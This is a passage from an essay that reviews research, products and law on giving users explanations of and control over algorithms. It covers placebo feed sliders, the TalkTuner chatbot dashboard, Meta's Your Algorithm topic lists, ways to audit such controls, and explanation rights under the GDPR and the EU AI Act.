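If that is what happened, the lower relevance scores may partly reflect a difference between the students' goal and the researchers' measure. But the students' reports are evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because people looking for news they hadn't read should have found more events, and the students found fewer.

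Many students said in interviews that editing words gave them too little control, because they had expected each change to have a larger effect. Their rating of how useful it was to add words fell from 4.1 to 2.9 between the two sessions. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007) tested another news site with an editable profile and also concluded that people should change their profiles with caution.

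Editing words can also help. Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 search experiment in which people did 15 per cent better when they could see and change the words the program had added to their query. A searcher usually knows what she wants at that moment, and a bad word affects only one search, whereas a bad word in a profile affects every list until she finds and corrects it.

### How much freedom forecasters want

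People often reject a statistical model's forecasts after learning that it makes mistakes, even if they make larger mistakes themselves. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they could change its forecasts.

Participants used nine facts about each of a number of real high school students to predict how the student had ranked on a mathematics test, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They knew that a model had used the same nine facts and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but they got no explanation of any individual forecast. The experiments therefore test the effect of control when people have little transparency.

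In the first two experiments, one with 288 people in a laboratory and one with 816 people online, most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. The researchers varied how much people could alter the model's forecasts if they chose it. The percentages who chose the model were:

| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 47 |
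| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73 | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76 | 71 |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | not tested | 71 |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | not tested | 68 |

People wanted some control, but they cared little about how much. The model was typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so a forecaster who could change each forecast by at most 2 could reduce the average error by no more than 2. Yet almost as many people chose to use the model with this limit as with a limit of 10. Most people also changed forecasts by less than they were allowed to. The average change was 5 percentiles with the limit of 10 and 1.3 with the limit of 2.

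People who could change the model's forecasts were more accurate than people who couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model. The changes themselves seldom improved the forecasts. In the third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 people a method for the first ten forecasts. People who could change the model's forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than people who had to accept them unchanged. People who could change them by at most 10 percentiles did about as well as the model.

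Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts. The average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on their own judgment, 20.3 for those who changed the model's forecasts freely, 17.9 for those who changed them within the limit, and 18.2 for those who used the model alone. These averages partly reflect differences between the people who chose each method. But the researchers decided which options each person had, and people offered limited changes did better overall than people offered unlimited ones.

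After the first round, people who could change the model's forecasts only within a limit were as satisfied as those who could change them freely, and both groups were more satisfied than people who could change nothing. Having had some control also made people more willing to give it up. In the second round, 30 per cent of those who had been able to make changes chose to use the model alone, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. One reason may be that the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not yet found out how hard forecasting was.

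People are more willing to accept forecasts they can adjust, whether the forecasts come from a model or another person. In a further experiment, letting people change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted a model's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who accepted another person's from 21 to 41 per cent.

Forecasters in these experiments could change the model's outputs but not the model, so a bad change affected only one prediction. They also had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that when forecasters do have such information, large changes may improve accuracy and a tight limit could do harm. A teacher who knows that a student was ill on the day of the test should be able to move that student's forecast by more than 2 percentiles.

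### Controls that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) tested whether people would be content with no control over a social media feed if they didn't know they had none. In an interview study and an online experiment, people could move a slider that supposedly selected posts by popularity. The slider worked for some of them, but for others it was a placebo that selected posts at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The placebo raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

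When the feed did not match their expectations, people often blamed themselves, even when the slider's effect was random. Vaccaro and colleagues also looked at how people used the real settings on their own social media accounts. These settings made little difference to satisfaction, and people often resorted to tricks such as scrolling quickly past posts they didn't want.

A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues showed Twitter feeds to 762 people from a random sample of American adults. Each person browsed for one minute with a working popularity slider, a placebo slider or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two versions of the feed was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale.

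The average effect was small partly because most people did not use the controls. Only 28 per cent of those with the placebo slider used it, as did 32 per cent of those with the working one. But the average effect was still small in follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users, more than half of whom used a slider.

Hsu and colleagues tried to find out why a placebo might please people at all. They considered four explanations, each of which predicted a different result:

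- People expect the slider to improve the feed, and so they see an improvement after using it.
- People enjoy clicking on things.
- People value having a control available, even if they leave it alone.
- Random posts are more varied than posts in order of time, so the placebo really does improve the feed.

Some participants got a button that only swapped the first two threads in the feed, to test the second explanation, and others got a random feed with no control, to test the fourth. Neither made people noticeably more satisfied. People who had a slider but didn't use it were not more satisfied either. People who used a slider, whether real or placebo, were slightly more satisfied, which fits the explanation based on expectations. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance that a person would report feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent.

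This evidence is indirect because Hsu and colleagues avoided asking people what they expected, since asking can change expectations. People also chose whether to use the slider, and the researchers adjusted for several differences between users and non-users but may have missed others.

The original experiment may have found a larger effect because its slider was useful even when it was random. That feed showed only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up others. In the later experiment, people could see more posts by scrolling. If this explanation is right, part of the original "placebo" effect came from being able to see more posts.

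### If the feeling of control is cheap to produce

High user ratings are weak evidence that a control works. Users of a placebo slider felt about as much in control as users of a working one, and people in Smith-Renner's experiment were less frustrated when they could give feedback, even though the researchers never applied it. Experimenters can get better evidence by comparing a working control with a fake one or by measuring something other than opinion, as Dietvorst did with test results and Ahn did with the relevance of articles. The music study did neither, so some of what its participants gained from adjusting weights may have come from believing that adjusting helped.

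In Hsu's study, the working slider was hardly more popular than no slider, so a company that cares only about satisfaction has little reason to build real controls. It also has little reason to use placebos, since it would gain very little from one and might lose its users' trust if they found out. The argument for real controls has to rest on what they allow people to do, such as getting rid of posts about a subject that distresses them.

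The self-blame that Vaccaro and colleagues observed supports the worry that controls shift responsibility onto users. It suggests that some users will assume a bad feed is their fault even if the company never says so, and will keep trying different settings when they could have complained or left.

Hsu and colleagues think placebo controls on social media are rarely ethical, although they allow for exceptions. They imagine a user with an eating disorder who asks to see more dieting videos. The platform might ignore her request, on the theory that she would endorse this to protect her health. But it could protect her equally well by refusing openly, and she would then know that the button had not worked.

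Dietvorst's participants had limited but real control. They knew exactly how far they could change a forecast, and the changes counted towards their pay. The limit benefited them because it led them to use a better forecast than their own. An organisation can honestly offer the same kind of control by stating the limit. These experiments don't show that people will always accept so little control, since the participants had only a small bonus at stake on a task they had never done before.

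The feeling of control may also be harder to produce than psychologists once believed. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) report 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it really improved their chances. Earlier research had suggested that merely choosing a lottery ticket makes people think they are more likely to win.

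That finding is about beliefs, and a person can enjoy having a choice without believing that it helps. Hsu and colleagues noticed a similar ambiguity in their own questions. In the follow-up experiments, people who had not used the slider still reported feeling more in control, but they were not more satisfied. They may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while people who used the slider may have meant that they had changed it. Only the feeling of having changed the feed seemed to make people like it more.

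### Perceived fairness of decisions

People who receive a decision from an algorithm usually can't adjust the algorithm, but they may get an explanation, an assurance that a human oversees the system, or a way to contest the result. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied how each of these affects whether people think a decision is fair.

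*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) found that explanations improved people's view of the information they received, while being able to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. It found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness, and suggests that the mere presence of a human may not be enough to make a decision seem fairer. One possible reason is that oversight gives the person affected nothing to do. Applicants can see whether they can appeal, but not how carefully an official reviewed their file.

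On these results, an explanation and a right to contest are not substitutes, because they address different complaints. An applicant may understand why a bank refused her and still think it unfair that nobody will listen to her reply. The results therefore support combining transparency with a right to contest over transparency alone, but they do not show that people need to be able to change the model to feel fairly treated.

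Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that researchers have too often treated explanations as ends in themselves, and should study them in relation to the right to contest. She thinks people who want to contest a decision need both an account of the outcome and the organisation's reasons for developing and using the system. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about employers' personality tests.

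Perceived fairness has the same weakness as perceived control. An appeals process that never reverses a decision might make the procedure seem as much fairer as one that corrects many mistakes, at least until people use it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to count how many people appeal and how many succeed, and check whether the successful appeals were the ones that deserved to be.

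### A dashboard for a chat assistant

Chat assistants also infer things about their users, and these inferences can affect their answers. A model may give worse answers to someone who seems less educated, or give people the answers their apparent politics suggest they want. A user could ask the assistant what it has inferred about her, but language models often give convincing explanations of their answers that have little to do with how they produced them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead looked for these inferences in the model's internal representations.

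They worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old. As it processes a conversation, the model represents each piece of text as a list of 5,120 numbers at every one of its layers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read four characteristics of the user from these numbers: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each probe computes

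confidence = σ(*θ* · *x*),

where *x* is the list of numbers, *θ* is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. One probe might give the confidence that the user is an adolescent, for instance, and another that she is an older adult.

To train a probe, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew, so they had two language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a given age, gender, education or status. They then added an unfinished sentence like "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation, and trained the probe on the chatbot's internal numbers at the end of that sentence. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. Real people may be harder to read, since the language models were told to make the characteristic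 show.

To change the picture, the system adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the model's numbers while it writes an answer:

*x* → *x* + *Nv*.

Here *N* sets the strength of the change, and the researchers set it to 8 in ten of the model's layers. They got better results when they took the direction from a second set of probes than when they used the weights *θ* from the reading probes. They had trained the second set on the numbers at the end of the user's last message, which contain what the model needs to answer the request, whereas they had trained the reading probes at a point where the model was about to describe the user.

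Chen, Wu and colleagues tested whether the changes worked by asking 30 questions for each characteristic, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question with opposite settings, for example male and female, and asked GPT-4 to tell which was which. It succeeded for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions with the second set of probes and 80 to 93 per cent with the reading probes. By this test, the dashboard's controls do affect the model's answers. But the researchers had picked questions whose answers were likely to depend on the characteristic, so the test doesn't show how often changing a setting would alter answers that ought to stay the same.

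The display and the controls therefore use different probes, so a user who sees "male, 80 per cent" and changes it is not changing the same quantity she has just read. The two quantities are closely related, since each set of probes can also be used fairly well for the other purpose. Still, a display can describe a model accurately without showing the best place to change it, which complicates the hope that users can correct a model simply by editing its explanation.

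The dashboard, called TalkTuner, appears beside an ordinary chat window. Each characteristic starts as "unknown" and is updated during the conversation, with a percentage showing the model's confidence. The user can click an arrow to fix a value at 100 per cent or zero, and the assistant then rewrites its answer. She can also undo the setting. Her changes affect only her own conversations.

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner in open-ended conversations based on set scenarios. They appreciated seeing what the model had inferred about them, and the display helped them discover biased behaviour. They used the controls to explore and reduce it, and reported a greater sense of control. Sixteen of the 19 were students or researchers, most had a background in science or technology, and all had used chatbots before. People with less experience might not think of testing an assistant by changing the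 gender it assumes they are. The researchers ran the study to gather reactions and design ideas, and its findings about the sense of control are based on self-reports.

TalkTuner's most useful feature may be that people can repeat a question with one assumption changed. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the assistant first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. Someone who saw only the second answer would have no reason to doubt it, and a display that read "lower status" would not show her that this assumption had made the answer false. She would find out by changing the setting and asking again.

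Once the user has found the fault, she can correct it for herself by changing the status the model assigns her. Everyone else the model classifies as poor would still get the wrong answer about flights, including people who never open the dashboard. Only a change to the shared model would help them, and she could contribute to that by reporting what she found.

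## What happens when products offer explanations and controls

Your Algorithm, Meta's editable list of inferred interests, brings the idea behind the TalkTuner dashboard to Instagram and Facebook. But no researcher asks people who open it to make corrections, and Meta earns more when they keep scrolling.

### From buttons to topic lists

Facebook's earlier controls let users give feedback on single posts. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced two buttons, "Show more" and "Show less", which the company later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". According to a company statement quoted in Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*, "Show more" would temporarily raise the ranking score of a post and others like it, and "Show less" would temporarily lower it.

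Like moving one of Bob's hockey messages to another folder, a tap on "Not interested" doesn't show the reason for it. Facebook has since started asking users for their reasons. Social Media Today reported that Facebook would add topics to the menu behind the X on each post, which had offered only snoozing and reporting. Hutchinson reports that in October 2026 Facebook also began asking some people who tapped "Interested" or "Not interested" follow-up questions that they can answer in their own words.

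Your Algorithm starts from topics instead of posts. Instagram first tested it in October 2025, according to Social Media Today, and launched it in the US two months later. Instagram then brought it to the search page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Instagram describes it as one system, so removing a topic while watching short videos also affects the main feed. Facebook already had its own topic list when it added plain-language requests in October. Meta promises that recommendations will respond within the same session, according to a statement quoted by Sunil (2026) in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*.

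Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) notes that companies have often resisted explaining their ranking systems, which they regard as a "secret sauce", despite pressure from regulators and users. A topic list is an easy concession because it shows a user something about herself while revealing almost nothing to competitors about how Instagram ranks posts.

### What the list explains

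Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the reasoning behind the feature in a June 2026 statement, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. He argues, much as Liao and Vaughan do, that people can't have agency over a system unless it has an interface they understand. He also concedes that following accounts, once a useful way to shape one's feed, "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over.

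He says language models made the list possible. Ranking systems have long represented each post as an embedding, a series of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar posts close together. A photograph of an actor's outfit lies near a stylist's video about menswear. People couldn't read these positions, but language models can now examine a cluster of neighbouring posts and describe it in words, such as "men's fashion". Instagram shows users these descriptions and lets them reply in the same terms.

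The words are therefore a translation of what the ranking system uses, and can lose information. Suppose someone finishes running videos only when they are short and funny. If her list shows "running", it leaves out the length and the humour. She might remove "running" because long training videos bore her, and lose the clips she enjoyed. Meta has written that its recommendation algorithms use thousands of signals, and a list of a few topics can't represent most of them.

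The list can also go wrong when the system misclassifies a clip. About a month after the launch, the reporter for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* added "snowboarding" to the list. The first clip that then appeared was tagged "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing. The tag may well have been a faithful explanation, since the system apparently chose the clip because it had wrongly classified it as snowboarding.

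None of the topic controls can correct that mistake. The reporter wanted snowboarding, so removing the topic would have been the wrong fix. Tapping a label such as "From Running" lets a user see related posts or update her preferences, but neither option lets her report that a clip shows a different sport. The sport in a video is the same for every viewer, so the correction should be made in the shared model.

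Instagram's executives differ on whether removing a topic corrects a false inference or expresses a preference. Tessa Lyons, a vice president, told Good Morning America that users can remove interests if "we get it wrong" (*Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature*, 2025). Mosseri presents it as a way for people to say what they want. The system should learn different things in the two cases. If a user never liked dieting videos and only paused on one out of disgust, the system should stop treating her pauses on similar clips as interest. If she used to like them and has had enough, her earlier pauses did show interest, and only her wishes have changed. A follow-up question could distinguish the two cases.

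### How an edit enters the ranking

A newly added topic gets extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), which summarises a November post on Meta's engineering blog about the Facebook version. As a simplified example of what a temporary weight can do, suppose a system predicts how much a user will like each post, multiplies that prediction by a weight that is normally 1, and shows her the posts that score at least 0.3. She has never watched climbing videos on the app, so the system predicts only 0.2 for them and they don't appear.

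She adds "climbing", which raises the weight for that topic to 2. The videos now score 0.4 and enter her feed. If she watches several to the end, the prediction might rise to 0.35, high enough to keep them there when the weight returns to 1. If she scrolls past them, the prediction stays at 0.2 and they leave her feed when the period ends.

A temporary weight solves a problem, since a system that learns from behaviour can't learn about videos it never shows. It also makes the edit a request for a trial, after which the system relies on the user's behaviour again. That suits someone who is curious about climbing, but it suits less well a person who adds "Spanish lessons" because she wants to watch fewer football clips and who will still stop at those clips when they appear. She has used the list to override her habits, but the simplified system goes back to following them once the extra weight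 has gone.

Duration matters even more for removals. Someone who removes the topic of dieting because she is recovering from an eating disorder needs it to stay removed. Under the 2022 rules, "Show less" worked only temporarily. When the posts came back, a user who didn't know this might have concluded that the button had never worked.

Other controls on Meta's apps set a fixed rule instead of changing a score. Meta gives the example of a vegetarian who uses a list called Hidden Words to hide suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain "meat" or "steak". People can also snooze suggested posts for 30 days, or switch to a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. A fixed rule is crude, so the vegetarian would also lose recipes for cauliflower steak. But she can check it herself, because a single suggested post with "steak" in the caption shows that the rule has failed. A control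 that offers "less" of a topic is harder to check, because seeing one more dieting video is little evidence that it has failed.

### Feedback that reaches everyone

Your Algorithm adjusts recommendations for an individual user, but Meta also collects feedback that changes the ranking more widely. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily one-question survey that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. The engineers used the answers to train a small additional layer for the main ranking model. Since that model also ranks videos for people who never saw the survey, one person's answer can affect what others see.

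The engineers weight the answers because some kinds of people are more likely to be asked or to reply. Suppose half of all viewers watch only occasionally but supply a tenth of the answers. Each of their answers should count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each answer from a frequent viewer should count 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, times. If occasional viewers rate a type of video 2 on average and frequent viewers rate it 4, the unweighted average is 3.8 and the weighted average is 3.

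This procedure partly answers the objection that a few people with strong views and spare time would set the ranking for everybody else, because Meta chooses whom to ask and nobody can gain influence by answering more often. However, respondents give a number without seeing why the system chose the video, and they can't raise a subject that Meta hasn't asked about. Someone who thinks the ranking favours angry posts can give each of them a 1, but a 1 could equally mean that she isn't interested in the topic.

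On these apps, users get an explanation when they control their own feed, but not when they give the feedback that improves the shared model. EluciDebug's designers did nearly the opposite, using explanations to help people give the model better information. There is a case for Meta's arrangement. A person doesn't need to know how a ranking system works to say whether a video interested her, and Ghai and colleagues found that showing people a model's prediction can shift their answers towards it.

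The "Interested" and "Not interested" buttons may fall between the two. Meta says it had to train a model to predict people's preferences from relatively few taps on the older versions of these buttons. Such a model can use many people's taps to predict what someone who seldom taps would choose. If Meta's model does this, each tap strongly affects the user's own feed and slightly affects many other people's feeds, but the user can't see the effect on others.

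### Requests the controls did not accept

When Instagram extended Your Algorithm to the main feed, a reporter tried to use it to see more from people they already followed. The request "posts from people I follow" returned "no results found", according to Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. The feature accepted interests such as "rescue dogs" or "parenting humor" but could not handle requests about who had posted something.

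Instagram offers a separate feed for followed accounts. A user can see only those accounts or accept the main feed's mixture, but she couldn't use Your Algorithm to ask for more posts from her friends in the main feed. Mosseri defends the current balance by arguing that people now share personal moments in stories and private messages, which leaves too few posts from friends to fill an interesting feed. That may be true for most people, but it is a poor reason to refuse that option to someone whose friends still post. Mosseri also wrote that Instagram was working on requests for particular people, moods and types of content.

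In the earlier test, Engadget's reporter also tried to add "ads" to the list of things to see less of and got a similar response, an error message that suggested another topic. Meta keeps its advertising settings separate from its recommendation controls, so the request may have failed partly because it was made in the wrong place. The message implied instead that the word was unknown. A user would have learned more if it had explained that this list doesn't control ads and named the setting that does.

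The same list accepted "sponsored content", which could be worse for the user than the refusal. If the entry only affects ordinary posts about sponsorship, someone who added it to reduce advertising has a placebo control and no error message to warn her. Similarly, the reporter suspected that adding "AI" would reduce videos about artificial intelligence but not videos made with it.

Users can ask for much more in plain language, but the ranking system still has to be able to act on the request. A Facebook user might write, "more from my cousin, fewer strangers, and nothing that makes me anxious before bed". The software has to turn this into a person, a type of account, a mood and a time of day. If it can act on only one of the four, a friendly reply could make her think it had accepted them all. The old error message at least showed her the limits of the system's vocabulary. The chatbot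 could do better by listing which parts of a request it will apply, and for how long.

### How many people use the controls

People use explicit controls far less often than they like or comment on posts. Meta's engineers observed that someone might tap "Show more" or "Show less" once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Even at one like or comment a day, a system collects about 30 of them for every tap on a control. If the system weighted every signal equally, the tap would have little effect, which is another reason to give it extra weight.

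Social Media Today predicted that people wouldn't use Your Algorithm either, and argued that Meta is counting on this. Recommendations drive the growth in time spent on Meta's apps, so the company would lose if many people edited their topics and then scrolled less. On this view, the feature reassures people that they could take control, but most will prefer the convenience of letting software work out what they like. The article gives no figures on use, and its claims about Meta's motives are inferred. Mosseri claims, by contrast, that giving people a meaningful say will be good for Meta's business.

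A company that wanted people to leave a control alone would put it deep in a menu. Your Algorithm began behind a small icon in Instagram's video tab, with a second route through the settings. Instagram later made it easier to find by adding labels to posts, so a user who wonders why she is seeing a running video can tap the reason and change it there. Facebook has also put its new tools in the three-dot menu on every post. These changes count against the most cynical reading, that companies don't want people to use the controls, though a company might also make a control prominent because it expects people to notice it and then not bother to use it.

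A control can be valuable even if it gets little use. Someone may need to remove a topic only once, after a bereavement or a miscarriage, and care more about that edit than about a year of ordinary recommendations. People also leave controls unused for reasons other than not finding them. When Hsu and colleagues gave people a working slider, only about a third touched it. For most people, then, the default feed probably matters more than any setting.

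### Finding out whether an edit works

Meta's statements can reveal parts of the design, such as the temporary weight, that outsiders could not easily discover. But a statement that recommendations "respond in real time" would be true even if only one recommended post changed.

A journalist with one account can establish a refusal from a single error message, but can't tell much about a control's effect. The tagged clip that appeared after Engadget's reporter added "snowboarding" is consistent with a control that works quickly, but the reporter had no second account, without the edit, for comparison.

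To test such a control properly, an auditor needs an unedited feed for comparison. She could create pairs of accounts with the same viewing history, remove a topic from one account in each pair and count how often the topic appears in both. Small changes take many posts to detect. If removing a topic cut its share of the feed from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the standard formula for comparing two proportions shows that she would need about 430 posts from each feed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the share fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, she would need about 2,300. These figures assume that each post is independent of the last, but recommendations tend to come in runs, so a real test would need more posts.

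The auditor must also decide what the accounts do after the edit. If the automated accounts never linger on the removed topic, their behaviour reinforces the edit, and the control will look more effective than it is for a person who can't help looking. Volunteers with real accounts avoid this problem, but no two have the same history, and they may change how they scroll because they know about the test. She could randomly assign volunteers to edit or not, which makes the groups comparable on average but requires many more people.

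Timing can also change an audit's result. A test that ends the day after someone adds a topic measures the temporary weight, while a test a month later measures what remains of it, so two careful audits could disagree about the same control without either being wrong. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) also says that the models behind the feed and their inputs change frequently, so a result from June may not describe the product in December.

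Surveys can show whether people know that a control exists, what they wanted from it and whether they were satisfied, but not whether it worked, as the placebo sliders demonstrated. They are much more informative when combined with a randomised comparison. Meta already asks random viewers how well a video matches their interests. If it prompted a random half of a group to edit their topics and compared the two halves' answers over the following months, it could learn whether the prompt led to videos that people found more interesting. It would also have to report how many people edited their topics when prompted, because even a very helpful edit may barely change the average if only one person in twenty makes it.

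## What laws and courts require

Meta chose to build its topic lists and could withdraw them. Legal duties to explain a system are harder to drop. Some rules require only an explanation, while others also let people correct their data, have the decision reviewed or choose another setting.

| What the person can do next | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US); Article 86 of the AI Act (EU) |
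| Correct the data | Fair Credit Reporting Act (US); Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (EU) |
| Have the decision reviewed | Article 22(3) of the GDPR |
| Choose a setting | Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act (EU); China's rules on recommendation algorithms |

None of these rules lets a person decide how a shared model weighs its inputs. They show what lawmakers thought people were owed, but not whether the rights work in practice. Two European court cases give some reason to doubt that they do.

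### Reasons and data in US credit law

US law has long treated learning the reasons for a refusal and disputing the data behind it as separate matters. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, has required lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were refused. The regulation that implements it requires the specific, principal reasons, so a bank can't simply tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. It has to name something like insufficient income for the amount she requested.

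The bank does not have to explain more than that. The applicant can sue if the reasons suggest discrimination, but she has no general right to make the bank reconsider her application.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers the files that credit agencies keep on people. A lender that rejects an applicant because of her file must name the agency and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute its contents. If she disputes an entry, the agency must investigate for free, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or cannot be verified.

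Suppose a bank rejects an applicant and cites a missed payment that belongs to another person with the same name. The applicant can have the entry removed and apply again, although the bank doesn't have to reopen the first application. If the missed payment is hers, but she thinks the bank gives one late bill too much weight, the Act gives her no way to object. Freiesleben and colleagues described three grounds for reversing a decision, and US credit law helps mainly with one of them, a mistake in the file.

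### Explanation and review in the GDPR

The GDPR connects explanation more closely to the ability to challenge a decision. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

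Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that phrase created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it did. The case began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her little except that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

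An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had not explained itself sufficiently. The authority enforcing the ruling decided the firm had already done enough, so CK went to court again. The new court's expert thought the firm should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

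The Court of Justice ruled that CK can demand a short explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. She must be able to tell which of her personal data the system used. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

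The court derived these requirements from the main purpose of explaining an automated decision, which is to let a person express her view and contest the result. She can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. Vredenburgh similarly argues that people need explanations to hold institutions to account.

The court's example does not fit that purpose perfectly because, as Huang and Grote observed, counterfactual statements that help with recourse seldom help with a challenge. The judgment doesn't specify which changes a company must describe, so Dun & Bradstreet might tell CK that she would have passed with a higher income, but not that she would also have passed at a different address.

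The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The firm must explain how it arrived at the profile that led to the refusal, and why that profile differed from the score it sent CK. She can't easily check a short, plain account against the model. If a company objects that fuller information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

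Another part of Article 15 gives CK access to her data, and Article 16 gives her a separate right to have mistakes in it corrected. This works well for a wrong date of birth. A credit score is harder to correct because it predicts payments that CK never had the chance to make, so nobody can check whether it was right.

A review under Article 22(3) also concerns only the person who asks for it. If a reviewer agreed with CK, she could get her phone contract without any change to the scoring model, and the next person with the same record could still be rejected. More than five years after she won in the Austrian court, CK was still trying to get the explanation, and few people would pursue a case for that long over a contract worth €120 a year.

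A 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA established that Article 22 can cover scores even when a lender only consults them. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an automated score itself counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 still doesn't cover someone whose score was a minor consideration among several.

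### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some people whom Article 22 leaves out. Its Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final choice (European Commission, *Article 86*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), these include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

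Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a rejected job applicant no right to a review. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups that campaigned for the right to an explanation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But the article provides no procedure for a challenge, so the applicant would have to find one elsewhere, for instance in discrimination law. It also applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that the article's practical impact may be limited because the GDPR overshadows it.

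Together, these rules may give people an explanation and a review when a machine decides alone, but only an explanation when a human decides with a machine's help. That is reasonable if the human really considered the case, but it protects people poorly if she approves whatever the system recommends.

It is also unclear who can currently use Article 86. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, the general start date of the AI Act. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone most duties concerning these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since August.

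However, a transitional rule may exempt almost every system now in use. Article 111(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules take effect. The Act applies to the operators of those systems "only if" the systems' design changes significantly from that date. Operators include both the companies that supply a system and the organisations that use it. Read literally, this means a bank that bought its scoring system in 2025 does not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 unless the system's design changes significantly after the postponed rules take effect.

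A court might prefer a narrower reading based on the rule's purpose. The preamble to the amending law, on EUR-Lex, describes a grace period that gives suppliers more time and spares them new requirements and certification. A bank can explain a decision without redesigning anything, so this purpose gives little reason to delay explanations. Until a court settles the point, a rejected applicant has a safer claim under the GDPR, if Article 22 covers her case.

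If the literal reading prevails, the exemption could last for many years, because a company that sells one unit of a system before the deadline could keep selling the same model as long as its design stays the same. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by European digital rights groups and other campaigners, warns that this encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by a separate deadline, 2 August 2030.

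### Settings for recommender systems

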